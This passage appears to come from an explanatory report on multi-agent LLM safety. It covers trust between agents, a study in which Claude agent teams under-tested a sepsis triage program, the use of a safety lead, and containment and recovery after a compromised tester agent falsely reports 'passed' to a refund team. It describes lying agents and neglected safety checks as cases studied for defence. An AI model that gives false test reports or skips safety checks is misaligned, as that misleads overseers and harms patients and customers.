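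Distrust is only part of the problem in such groups. Anthropic compares the results with research on people, who often don't mention facts that only they know, or give up once the group seems to agree. The test measures only the final vote, so a low score could mean that agents kept quiet, that the others ignored them, or both. Making agents more trusting would help only with agents being ignored.

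Greater trust would also help a liar, such as the scout in Anthropic's other test. Anthropic therefore points to institutions that make trust depend on circumstances. Courts, for example, give less weight to testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and often have no reputation to lose.

The refund team would probably benefit most from an easy way to check claims. If only the coder objects that the log contains no test output, the planner can look at the log without having to decide whether the coder or the tester is more trustworthy.

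### Making one agent responsible for safety

Teams can also miss a problem because every agent assumes checking is someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

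With Mythos Preview, the team's score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two other models. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than a single agent did, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed.

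Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only four points. These habits statistically account for most of the gap, but the adjustment cannot prove that they caused it.

The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. This raised the team's score by 26 points on average, and with Mythos Preview it brought testing and repair back to about the level of a single agent. When the manager also wrote a safety document, the gain rose to 32 points. The document alone added 15 points but did not make agents test more, so it probably helped by making their decisions more cautious.

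Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Earlier experiments with added checking roles also gave mixed results. A reviewer may correctly approve one module while nobody checks whether the modules work safely together.

The evidence is weaker for the other programming task, a system that recommended news articles. The gap there was 3 to 17 points, and neglected checks consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. All the models were Claude models, and no agent was trying to deceive the others.

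A safety lead in the refund team would have a reason to run the finished form and might discover that it fails, which would expose the false "passed" report even if no one suspected the tester. But if the lead could change any file, it would be the most useful agent for an attacker to compromise. The shop could reduce this risk by letting the lead block a release but not edit or publish the code.

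### Containment and recovery

Containment stops an attack from spreading, while recovery corrects what the attack has already changed. If the shop's owner disconnects the tester, the attack is contained, but several things still need repair.

| What remains after isolation | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| False entries in the log, summaries and shared memory | Finding and correcting every copy, including reworded ones |
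| Permissions that other agents granted because of the lie | Withdrawing them and replacing any passwords the tester may have seen |
| Code and decisions that relied on the false result | Testing the code and making the decisions again |
| Wrong refunds that customers have already received | Contacting customers and correcting payments where possible |

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, note that a failure is difficult to contain without knowing which agent, message and step caused it. Undoing the damage is also much harder when several agents share memory than with a single agent. For example, if a planner agent has rewritten a tester agent's "the tests passed" as "the refund form is ready", a search for the tester's words will not find the planner's entry. Good provenance records would link the two entries.

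Of the tested defences, PropGuard comes closest to full recovery within a discussion, because it cleans false memories and reruns the work that depended on them. However, it cannot recall an email or payment that has already been sent. AcMAS corrects an agent's response by pushing the agent's activations towards normal, but it does not delete false entries from shared memory, so the agent may read them again later.

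AGATE's approvals expire, which limits how long an attacker can use one, but expiry does not undo what an agent did while the approval was valid. AGATE's records also help investigators reconstruct what happened. In 63 test scenarios on each of two platforms, Zhang and colleagues replayed the records and recovered the same sequence of events that the live system had shown.

Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main gaps in current defences. They also stress that a preventive defence has to act before the harm becomes irreversible. SafeFlow does this by holding dangerous actions, and Xie and colleagues' claim checker worked only when it held back false claims. The refund team could likewise publish the form to a test site first and open it to customers only after an independent test run.

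The order of repairs matters too. If the owner restarts the tester before cleaning the shared memory, the tester may read the false entry and record another "passed". The owner should therefore stop new releases, withdraw the permissions, correct the records and rerun the tests before letting the agents resume work.
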